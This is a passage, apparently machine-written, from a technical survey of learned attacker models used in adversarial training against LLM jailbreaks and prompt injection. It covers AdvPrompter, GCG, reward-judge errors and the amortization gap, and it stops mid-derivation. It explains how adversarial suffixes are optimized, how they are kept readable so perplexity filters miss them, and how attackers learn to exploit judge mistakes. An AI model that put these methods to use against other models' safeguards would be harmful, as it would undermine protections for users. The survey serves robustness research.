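# Learned attacker models as approximate solvers of the worst-case problem in adversarial training

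## Worst-case training and why the attacker is learned

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail. While ordinary training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, adversarial training first replaces each example with the most damaging version an attacker could supply, then adjusts the model to do well on that version. The method developed in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Developers of large language models now use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out harmful answers, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the emails, files or web pages that a model reads while it works.

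Most of the computation goes into finding the most damaging version of an input. For images, a short calculation seems to come close. For text, the search is slow, so developers often train a second language model to write damaging prompts directly. Below, "attacker" means the model that writes adversarial inputs, and "defender" means the model being protected. A trained attacker is fast, but its prompts are not guaranteed to be the worst case.

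### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimization wrapped around a maximization. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L(\theta, x')$$

θ is the defender's parameters, which training adjusts. The $x_i$ are the $n$ training examples. $A(x_i)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for example $x_i$, and the loss $L(\theta, x')$ is large when the defender does badly on input $x'$. The inner maximization finds the allowed input with the largest loss for one example and a fixed defender. The worst-case loss is the average of these largest losses over the examples, and the outer minimization looks for the θ that makes this average small.

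For example, if $x_i$ is a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, then $A(x_i)$ contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_i$ by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the defender gives to "frog". At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If some allowed picture lowers the probability to 0.05, the loss on that picture is about 3.0, so the inner maximum is at least that large.

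For a request for help with a phishing scam, $A(x_i)$ might hold the request followed by any suffix of up to 30 tokens (words and word fragments). The loss has to be large when the defender is likely to comply. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use the log-probability of a harmful answer minus the log-probability of a refusal. They also point out that the goal is different from the one for images. An altered picture of a frog must still show a frog, or the correct label changes, but an altered prompt only has to trigger a harmful answer, even if its meaning changes. That makes the allowed set for text very wide and somewhat arbitrary. A model may refuse an elaborately optimized string and still comply when the same request is written in another language or in the past tense.

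Using the maximum loss instead of the average can change which defender is preferred. Suppose an example has three allowed inputs. Defender A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5 on them, while defender B has a loss of 1.0 on all three. A is slightly better on average (0.9 against 1.0), but B is much better in the worst case (1.0 against 2.5), so the worst-case objective selects B.

Mądry and colleagues stress that a small worst-case loss is a guarantee, because it covers every allowed input. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and the loss on any input a search finds is only a lower bound on that maximum. If the search misses the third input in the toy example, defender A appears to have a worst-case loss of 0.1, and training settles on the wrong model. The same thing happened with a real CIFAR-10 classifier. Trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step, it kept 95.1% accuracy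 under that attack but 0.0% under an attack of seven smaller steps. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that the one-step attack produces, which the network learned to handle.

### Searching afresh for each example

Per-example search solves the inner maximization from scratch for every example. For images the usual method is projected gradient ascent, which the literature mostly calls projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss. It starts from a random allowed picture and repeats

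$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel a distance α in its direction, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the edge. For example, a pixel with original value 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 with α = 2 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, 127 and then 128, where the projection keeps it. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10, so the search adds seven forward and backward passes to each ordinary training pass. They found some evidence that the search works: from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, it ended in many different places with very similar losses. They acknowledge that a rare, much higher peak could still exist, but gradient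 methods did not find one.

Prompts can't be changed in such small steps. A token can only be swapped for another or left alone, and with Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary there are about 10^135 possible suffixes of 30 tokens. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest which swaps look promising. It draws a batch of candidate swaps, runs the defender on each one, keeps the best and repeats. Running the defender on the candidates takes most of the time. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), each example needs (candidates + 1) × (attack steps) forward passes in every training iteration. Even a short search of five steps, with 512 candidates, needs 2,565 passes for one prompt.

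*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the compute used by two kinds of adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, adapted to classify film reviews. Training with token search took 3,750 trillion arithmetic operations per step, even though it reused a pool of earlier attacks. Training took 167 trillion per step when the search altered the model's internal activations instead of its input text. Activations are continuous, unlike tokens, so the search can use PGD.

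A drawback of altering activations directly is that the result need not correspond to any text a person could type, and the evidence for the method so far is mixed. In He and colleagues' experiment, it took less compute than token search and produced a more robust classifier. GCG succeeded against that classifier 2% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained on token search. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a continuous search over input embeddings to defend against prompt injection. It was faster than token search, but they did not find it effective.

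### Replacing the search with a model

A learned attacker is a conditional language model. Given an example $x$, it writes an adversarial input $x'$ one token at a time, with probability

$$p_\phi(x' \mid x) = \prod_t p_\phi(x'_t \mid x, x'_{<t})$$

where φ stands for the attacker's own parameters and $x'_{<t}$ for the tokens written so far. Training raises the probability of inputs on which the defender does badly. After that, a new example costs one short generation and no search. The general term for this is amortization: a model learns to predict the solutions of many related optimization problems, and the cost of learning spreads over all of them. The model need not even be fitted to one defender. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), a few samples from a pretrained model take the place of the search.

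*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) made the clearest early case for the approach. Its attacker, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, wrote an adversarial suffix in one to two seconds. GCG took 20.6 minutes per prompt, and AutoDAN, a search that favours readable text, took 22.9. This gap matters for defence because training uses many prompts. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned each defender on 2,000 adversarial prompts, which GCG would take about four weeks to find one after another. The learned attacker would need a little over an hour, even at two seconds per prompt.

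The attacker must first be trained, which took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs, about as long as 47 GCG searches. Using the learned attacker therefore saves time for anyone who needs more than about 50 prompts against the same defender.

These are 2024 figures, and search has become faster since. The fastest gradient-based methods now need roughly one GPU-minute per prompt, according to Chen and colleagues. At that speed, the same attacker would save GPU time only after about 2,000 prompts, and the count restarts whenever the defender changes enough that the attacker needs refitting. Chen and colleagues chose to search. A general-purpose language model proposed eight injections per round for 30 rounds, and the best of the 240 went into training. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, not counting the attacker and judge models, which they accessed through a commercial interface. They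 considered training an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender, but judged it "almost infeasible outside frontier industry labs".

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained together with a population of defenders, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. OpenAI has used precursors of this attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red still searches, since it can try drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack, and most of what it has learned is how to search well.

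The efficiency argument for a learned attacker therefore holds only when the attacker supplies very many prompts for each round of fitting, as it does when a developer runs adversarial training at scale.

### The reference model, the judge and ASR@k

Most learned attackers come with a second, frozen language model, the reference model, which keeps their output close to ordinary text. The usual training objective for the attacker is

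$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a damaging input and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over inputs the attacker writes, of the log-ratio between their probability under the attacker and under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree. Paulus and colleagues used a simpler penalty, on suffixes that the reference model finds improbable, and the effect was large. Against the defender Vicuna-7b their suffixes had a perplexity of 12, which corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens at each position. GCG's universal suffix, a single string meant to work on every request, had a perplexity above 91,000, and a simple filter catches text like that. But the penalty also changes the problem.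 An input that does great damage and reads as gibberish can now score below a milder one in good English. Some attackers go without the penalty, including one that Chen and colleagues trained to test their defence. (The "reference model" in their own loss is a different thing, an anchor for the defender.)

The reward usually comes from a judge, which is a program or another language model that scores the defender's responses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, the judge rates how fully each response meets the attack's objective. The attacker and defender train in alternating phases, the attacker on that score and the defender on its complement.

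The judges that decide whether an attack succeeded make mistakes. Paulus and colleagues mainly used a keyword check that counts an attack as failed if the response contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". It counted one attack as failed even though the response apologized and then gave the harmful details, and it counted another as successful even though the suffix had turned the request into something harmless. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that a benchmark's official word-matching rule had wrongly counted 67 attacks as successful, often because the target word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". Their replacement, which requires nine separate judgments by language models to agree, made no errors on the same responses.

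Such scoring errors do more harm in training than in measurement, because an attacker trained on a flawed score can learn to cause the errors. For example, Wallace and colleagues had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the defender to translate it.

The standard measure of an attacker's strength is the attack success rate (ASR@$k$), the share of examples for which at least one of $k$ attempts produces a response that the judge classifies as harmful. On unseen requests to Vicuna-7b, Paulus and colleagues' attacker reached 33.4% at $k = 1$ and 87.5% at $k = 10$. If every attempt had the same 33.4% chance of succeeding on every request, ten independent attempts would succeed on $1 - 0.666^{10}$, or about 98%, of requests. The lower measured rate means that requests differ in difficulty, and that some resist nearly all of this attacker's attempts. With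 a stricter judge, the two rates fell to 22.7% and 72.8%.

A low attack success rate (ASR) may reflect a strong defender or a weak attack. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with an earlier method to resist prompt injection. A fixed set of injection templates succeeded on 1.8% of examples, while an adaptive search with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded on 89.1%.

Whether training against a learned attacker still counts as worst-case training depends on how much loss the attacker misses compared with a separate search for each example. Part of that shortfall is the amortization gap, which arises because one model has to handle every example. It also depends on how many distinct exploits the attacker finds. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, and a defender cannot learn from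 attacks it never encounters. Finally, it depends on whether the defender's gradient, computed at the attacker's inputs, still points towards a lower worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues cite in support of their method, guarantees this for exact maximizers, but a learned attacker rarely finds one.

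## How one model stands in for many searches

A model that writes adversarial inputs in one pass approximates a function. For a fixed defender θ, this function takes each example $x$ to an allowed input on which the defender's loss is largest:

$$x^*_\theta(x) \in \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x')$$

The function that maps each example to its highest-loss input is called the solution mapping. If several inputs tie for the largest loss, any of them can serve as the value. For a request for help with a phishing scam, the value is the most damaging suffix of at most 30 tokens. No formula for the mapping exists. Per-example search approximates its value at one example, then starts from scratch on the next. A learned attacker $a_\phi$ is trained to approximate the whole mapping at once.

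One model might replace many searches because the searches are so alike. Xiong and Hsieh (2020) observe in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* that the maximization problems in adversarial training share the same loss function, network and weights, and differ only in the input and its label. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) collects cases from other fields where a model exploits such similarity. In one case, a variational autoencoder (a model that compresses and reconstructs images), the trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

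Text is a harder case than most in the tutorial. Amos mainly considers solutions that are vectors of real numbers and change smoothly with $x$. He reports that one-pass models do best when solutions are predictable and the examples are not too varied. A suffix, however, is a string of discrete tokens, and changing one word of a request may change the worst suffix completely.

### An unrestricted attacker loses nothing

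Worst-case loss averages a separate maximum for each example, while an attacker's training maximizes a single average. With no restriction on the attacker, the two come to the same number:

$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a(x_i)) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L(\theta, x')$$

Here $a$ ranges over all functions that return an allowed input for each example. The left side can't exceed the right, because $L(\theta, a(x_i))$ is never larger than the maximum for example $i$. It can't be smaller either, because the solution mapping is one of the functions $a$ and reaches the maximum for every example. The function must take as input everything the loss depends on, so if the same picture appears twice with different labels, the attacker must be given the label as well.

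A small example shows what happens when the attacker is restricted. Suppose there are three requests and two possible suffixes, P and Q, with these losses:

| | Suffix P | Suffix Q | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Request 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The worst-case loss is (3 + 2 + 4)/3 = 3.0, which an unrestricted attacker reaches by choosing suffixes P, Q and Q for requests 1, 2 and 3. If the attacker network is too small to tell request 1 from request 2, it must give both the same suffix. Its best choice is then P, P and Q, with an average loss of 2.67. An attacker that must use one suffix for every request does best with Q, with an average loss of 2.0.

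Restricting the attacker cannot raise the left side, so the best attacker in a restricted class gives a lower bound on worst-case loss. A badly fitted attacker gives a looser bound. The defender can therefore reduce its training loss without reducing its worst-case loss. In the example, a defender trained against P, P, Q gets no direct training signal to improve on request 2 with suffix Q.

Exchanging the optimization and the average takes more care when the distribution of examples is continuous. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the standard theorem, stated for minima. Besides technical conditions on the loss, the theorem requires the class of functions to be decomposable. Roughly, this means that using one function from the class on some examples and another on the rest always gives a function that is also in the class. Under these conditions, a function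 is optimal on average exactly when it is optimal at almost every example. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) states the general case as an inequality, which becomes an equality for decomposable classes. The class of neural networks of a fixed size is generally not decomposable, because combining two of them in this way may require a larger network.

Language models also sample their outputs, so the attacker's loss is an expected loss. An attacker that gives 70% probability to an input with loss 3.0 and 30% to one with loss 1.0 has an expected loss of 2.4. It reaches the maximum of 3.0 only if it puts all its probability on inputs with that loss. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the exchange for random perturbations of continuous inputs: the average of the per-example maxima equals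 the highest average loss over distributions that may depend on the example. The paper also shows that ordinary random data augmentation is a poor choice of this distribution, which makes it a very weak attacker in the same family.

### Two ways to fit the mapping

Amos sorts the training methods into two groups. Objective-based amortization raises the defender's loss at the attacker's own outputs:

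$$\max_\phi\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[L(\theta, x')\big]$$

Regression-based amortization first runs a search on each training example and then teaches the attacker to reproduce the result $\hat{x}_i$. For a language model, that means raising the probability of the text the search found:

$$\max_\phi\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\phi(\hat{x}_i \mid x_i)$$

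Regression is the simpler of the two, because it is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require running the defender while training the attacker. But the searches must still be run to produce the training targets, and amortization was meant to avoid that computation. Regression also doesn't account for how much an error weakens the attack. Of two suffixes that each differ from the target by one token, one may work as well as the target while the other is harmless.

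Ties between equally strong attacks cause another problem. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the defender's loss is equally high at −1 and +1 but zero at 0. If the search returns −1 for half of a group of similar examples and +1 for the rest, a model fitted by squared error will predict the average, 0, which is harmless. A language model fitted by log-probability avoids this because it can give half its probability to each solution.

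Objective-based training doesn't need solutions in advance, and when several inputs tie for the best solution, the model can learn to produce any of them. However, training can get stuck at a local optimum, and it usually needs gradients of the loss. Amos suggests that it should work best on problems that gradient search could have solved individually. A shared model may also succeed where search on a single example fails, because it has learned from other examples. A learned attacker can therefore find a higher loss than a particular search procedure does, but it can't exceed the true maximum.

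### The attack networks of 2017

With images, objective-based training is straightforward, and researchers tried it there first. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network to turn a picture into one that a given classifier would mislabel as a chosen class. They noted a similarity to artistic style transfer, where a trained network had recently replaced a slow gradient procedure for each picture. In simplified notation, they minimized

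$$\sum_i\ \beta\,\|a_\phi(x_i) - x_i\|^2 + \|f(a_\phi(x_i)) - r(f(x_i))\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $r$ rearranges them so that the chosen wrong class comes first. The classifier's weights stay frozen, but error gradients pass back through it to the pixels and from there into the attack network. A smaller β allows larger changes to the picture. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate of one design from 69.1% to 95.9%.

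Baluja and Fischer also tested whether an attack network works against classifiers it was not trained against. One network succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own classifier, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against the one that had the same architecture as the original and differed only in its random starting weights. The solution mapping depends on the classifier's parameters θ, so an attacker trained against one classifier may work poorly against another, even one with the same architecture.

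Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, put an attack network inside adversarial training. The network had three layers of 300 units, took a picture and its label as input, and could change each pixel by at most η, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. It was trained by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss, while the classifier was trained by gradient descent on the same loss. They described the network's outputs as a subset of all possible attacks, which they chose because it is manageable and doesn't require a new search for each new picture.

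Their results on MNIST show why the choice of subset matters. At η = 0.3, a classifier trained against single gradient steps misread at most 14.4% of digits under the gradient attacks tested, but it misread all of them under an attack network trained on it. A classifier trained against attack networks did better, with errors of 1.8% against a newly trained attack network and 11.6% against a gradient step. The 11.6% comes from a weak, one-step attack, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a thorough search. On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, and gradient attacks were very effective against classifiers trained against attack networks.

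Hamm and Mehra saw an unavoidable trade-off in choosing the class of attacks to optimize over. A large class is hard to optimize over, but the worst attack in a small class does not represent the worst overall.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled token

The image methods rely on the chain rule. A small change in φ slightly changes the pixels, which slightly changes the loss, and multiplying the two rates of change gives the gradient used to adjust φ. This doesn't work with sampled tokens, because they are discrete and can't change slightly.

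Suppose an attacker writes a single token, which is A with probability 0.40 and B otherwise. To sample the token, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes A if the number is below 0.40. If the draw is 0.7, the output is B. If training then raises the probability of A to 0.41, the same draw still gives B, and the defender's loss doesn't change. Only a draw between 0.40 and 0.41 would have changed the output, which would have jumped from B to A. For a fixed draw, the derivative of the output with respect to the probability is therefore zero almost everywhere. But the probability does affect the average reward. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability of A, so its slope is 1.

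Reinforcement learning recovers that slope by differentiating the probability of the output and leaving the output alone:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi}\big[r(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi}\big[r(x')\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x' \mid x)\big]$$

In the example, the derivative of log p at p = 0.40 is 1/0.40 = 2.5. Four draws in ten give A and contribute 2.5 each, while the other six earn no reward and contribute 0, so the average is 1, the correct value. The defender only needs to supply a reward, not a gradient. Baluja and Fischer had already mentioned this method for classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see.

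The drawback is a noisy training signal. If only one output in a thousand succeeds, the other 999 carry no signal. Paulus and colleagues had this problem when they trained their attacker with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It worked on a single request, but on the whole training set the objective improved only a little and the success rate did not rise. They attribute this to the rarity of successful suffixes and the choice among some 32,000 tokens at every position. Earlier work that optimized prompts this way had used vocabularies of about 50 to 200 tokens. Later attackers, such as the one in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, do learn from a judge's scores, so the approach can work.

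Preference optimization uses comparisons instead of scores. The attacker writes two inputs for the same example, and a judge decides which does more damage. Call the winner $x^+$ and the loser $x^-$. In the common form known as direct preference optimization, training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\phi(x^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\phi(x^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

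where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The loss falls as the attacker makes the winner more likely, and the loser less likely, than the reference model does. Both texts are fixed by this stage, so the gradient again runs only through their log-probabilities. For worst-case training the method has a drawback: it keeps the order and discards the margin. A pair with losses of 3.0 and 2.9 counts for as much as a pair with 3.0 and 0.1.

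Even with a differentiable replacement for sampling, gradients through a whole generated text would be unstable, because changing an early token alters the context for all later ones. Paulus and colleagues compare this to steering a jointed robot arm, where turning the first joint moves every segment after it. Fitting the attacker to a finished text avoids the problem, because each token's probability depends on that text's earlier tokens, which stay fixed during the update.

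### AdvPrompter's alternation

Paulus and colleagues wanted to combine the goal of objective-based training with the stability of regression. They search for an output slightly better than the attacker's own, fit the attacker to it, and repeat.

For a request $x$ and suffix $q$, the quantity to maximize is, with the signs reversed from theirs,

$$R(x, q) = \sum_t \frac{1}{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(q \mid x)$$

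The text $y$ is a fixed opening of a compliant answer, so the sum measures how likely the defender is to begin complying. The factor $1/t$ gives the first word full weight and the fourth a quarter, because the first words largely determine the rest of the answer. The last term is the readability penalty.

Each cycle has a search step and a fitting step:

$$\hat{q}_i \approx \arg\max_q\ R(x_i, q) + \mu \log p_\phi(q \mid x_i)$$

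$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\max_\phi\ \sum_i \log p_\phi(\hat{q}_i \mid x_i)$$

The term with weight μ keeps the target close to what the attacker already writes. It comes from relaxing a constraint. The original problem asks for suffixes with high $R$ that are also the attacker's own outputs. Paulus and colleagues replace that strict requirement with a reward for being likely under the attacker, which gives a single function of the suffixes and φ together:

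$$F(\phi, q_1, \dots, q_n) = \sum_i \big[R(x_i, q_i) + \mu \log p_\phi(q_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

The search step raises $F$ by changing the suffixes. The fitting step raises it by changing φ, and since $R$ does not depend on φ, this step only has to maximize the log-probabilities. If both steps were exact, $F$ could never fall. In practice both are approximate, and $F$ is not quite the attacker's expected reward, so the attacks themselves may still get worse.

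An invented example with one request, three suffixes and μ = 1 shows the cycle at work:

| Suffix | $R$ | Probability at first | $R + \log p$ | Probability after fitting | $R + \log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| B | 3 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| C | 5 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 2.70 |

C is the best suffix, but the attacker almost never generates it, so the first search selects B. Suppose B and C begin with the same words. Fitting the attacker to B then also makes C more likely, and the next search selects C. By then, the attacker's expected reward has risen from 0.32 to 1.7. If B and C shared nothing, fitting to B would leave C as unlikely as before, or more so, and the cycle would converge on B.

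The search builds a suffix one token at a time. It samples candidate tokens from the attacker, runs the defender to score each one, and keeps a few of the best partial suffixes. It doesn't need to compute the closeness term, because sampling from the attacker already favours likely tokens. Sampling this way also means the search needs fewer candidates, 48 per token against 2,048 for AutoDAN by Paulus and colleagues' count. The search uses the defender's output probabilities but needs no gradients through the defender. Early in training, it found worse suffixes than AutoDAN did, but its candidates improved as the attacker improved, and it later matched or beat AutoDAN on the same objective.

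A replay buffer stores 256 of the most promising targets, prioritizing those that succeeded against the defender, and the fitting step draws from it. Paulus and colleagues use the buffer to get more out of each search and to keep some variety in the targets.

The method is classified as objective-based, which correctly describes its goal, but every update to φ is a regression. A modest improvement in the suffix is enough for an update, whereas ordinary regression needs a finished solution for each example. When many suffixes are about equally good, the closeness term selects one that the attacker can nearly write already. The search has little to improve on if the attacker proposes no useful candidates. Against the chat version of Llama 2, the hardest defender in the tests, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts on only 7.7% of unseen requests. The figure rose to 46.1% when the attacker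 first learned from suffixes found against another model, Vicuna-13b, which suggests that its starting point had limited it more than its capacity had.

### Methods that look similar

Several other methods produce adversarial inputs without a full search for each example, or use a language model to write them. They differ in what they fit during training and how much computation they still need for each new example.

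| Method | What training fits | Work for a new example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example search | Nothing | A full search |
| Universal suffix | One string | None |
| Prompted model | Nothing | One or more generations, sometimes with feedback |
| Amortized attacker | A mapping from examples to inputs | One generation |
| Learned optimizer | A rule for taking steps | Several steps, each using the defender |

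A universal suffix is a constant function, like the attacker above that had to answer Q to everything. On the training examples, the best universal suffix can't beat the best attacker in a class that includes all constant functions. But this is guaranteed only for optimal solutions, which training may not find. Against Vicuna-7b, AutoDAN's universal suffix succeeded on 63.2% of unseen requests at the first attempt, nearly twice the rate of Paulus and colleagues' attacker.

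A prompted model receives instructions, and perhaps examples of past attacks, but nobody adjusts its parameters to the defender. It can still be useful. When Paulus and colleagues used the original Llama 2 as an attacker without any training, its success rate also rose with the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues' search uses a prompted model only to propose candidates, then selects among them afresh for each example, so the computation per example stays the same however many examples there are.

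A learned optimizer applies one learned search method to many problems, but it still runs a search for each. Xiong and Hsieh's, for instance, is a small recurrent network that takes the gradient at each pixel as input and outputs how much to change that pixel, over several steps per image. Amos calls such models semi-amortized because they use the objective while solving a new problem, and calls a model fully amortized if it produces a solution without using the objective.

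A fully amortized attacker can become semi-amortized after training. Paulus and colleagues replaced AutoDAN's gradient-based proposals with candidates from their trained attacker. This version ran about ten times faster than the original, with similar or better success. GPT-Red is also semi-amortized, since it can test drafts on the defender.

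## The amortization gap and how to measure it

Researchers first measured what a shared model loses against separate searches in variational autoencoders. These models assume that a short hidden code $z$ lies behind each picture $x$. One network, the decoder, turns codes into pictures, and training tries to raise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to a training picture. Calculating $\log p(x)$ exactly would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes. A second network, the encoder, avoids this. It looks at a picture and predicts a distribution $q$ over the codes that could have produced it, and training raises an easier quantity:

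$$\mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\big] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The bound is exact when $q$ matches the true distribution of codes for that picture.

An encoder is to pictures what a learned attacker is to requests. The alternative would be to search for the best $q$ afresh for every picture, and Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, used that search as a yardstick. If $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted kind for one picture, the total shortfall $\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]$, or inference gap, is the sum of two parts:

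$$\text{approximation gap} = \log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*] \qquad\quad \text{amortization gap} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$$

The approximation gap would remain even after a perfect search. For example, if the encoder can only output Gaussians and the true distribution has two peaks, no mean and variance will fit it. The amortization gap is the additional loss from predicting $q$ with a shared network.

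To find $q^*$ for each picture, Cremer and his co-authors started from a standard Gaussian instead of the encoder's prediction and took gradient steps on the mean and variance until the bound stopped improving. This was slow, so they used only 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 100 from a version of CIFAR-10 that reduces every colour channel to on or off. On each dataset, they trained one model with a Gaussian $q$ and another with a more flexible $q$. The gaps are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gap of one nat means that the bound understates a picture's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

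| Data | Form of $q$ | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On MNIST the approximation and amortization gaps are about equal, but on harder data the amortization gap makes up most of the total. On CIFAR-10, the flexible $q$ nearly removed the approximation gap, but the total gap only fell from 52.22 to 43.72 because the encoder still predicted $q$ badly.

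Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units cut the amortization gap of the Gaussian models from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In another test, Cremer and colleagues kept one trained MNIST decoder fixed and fitted new encoders with no hidden layers to it. The amortization gap was 43.22 with a Gaussian output and about 13 with the flexible outputs, whose extra parameters also made the encoder more powerful. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the network that predicts the solutions, even when the problems stay the same.

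Cremer and colleagues used simulated pictures to check their estimates of $\log p(x)$ from above as well as from below. They found that the two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1 nat for CIFAR-10, so they knew roughly where the top of the gap was. Attackers lack this check because a search over prompts gives only a lower bound.

### Capacity and training

A trained encoder may predict badly because no setting of its parameters would do better, or because training hasn't found the best setting. Cremer and colleagues' amortization gap includes both. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate them. Their application is drug dosing, where the encoder estimates how each patient's body handles a drug. Write $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the bound with the best $q$ for every patient, and $\mathcal{L}^*_\Psi$ for the best bound that any setting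 of the encoder can reach. The inference gap then has three parts:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}^*}_{\text{variational family gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}^* - \mathcal{L}^*_\Psi}_{\text{amortization gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}^*_\Psi - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{optimization gap}}$$

The variational family gap is another name for the approximation gap. Longer or better training can shrink the optimization gap, but only a different network can shrink the amortization gap in this narrower sense. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*_\Psi$ for a real network. The 500-unit encoder may have done better than the 200-unit one because it could represent better predictions, or only because it was easier to train.

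Rohleff and Schropp also prove that if the encoder's error never vanishes, the gradient of the objective still falls to a level proportional to that error, but they can't guarantee that it falls further. The error is of the order of the square root of the amortization and optimization gaps combined, so reducing both gaps to a quarter would halve the guaranteed level. In adversarial training, the attacker's gap also affects the defender's gradient.

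### The attacker's shortfall

An attacker's shortfall divides in much the same way, with an added part that comes from sampling. An encoder's output is the distribution itself, but an attacker has to sample a particular text from its distribution, and that text may be a poor one.

Let $W$ be the worst-case loss over everything in the allowed set, and $W_R$ the same quantity when inputs must also meet limits placed on the attacker, such as readability or a maximum length. Let $V_k$ be the loss of the best of $k$ independent outputs from the trained attacker, averaged over examples and over the randomness of sampling. Finally, let $V^*_K$ be the highest value of $V_K$ that any attacker of the same architecture could reach, for some large fixed number of tries $K$. Then, for an attacker that keeps to the limits,

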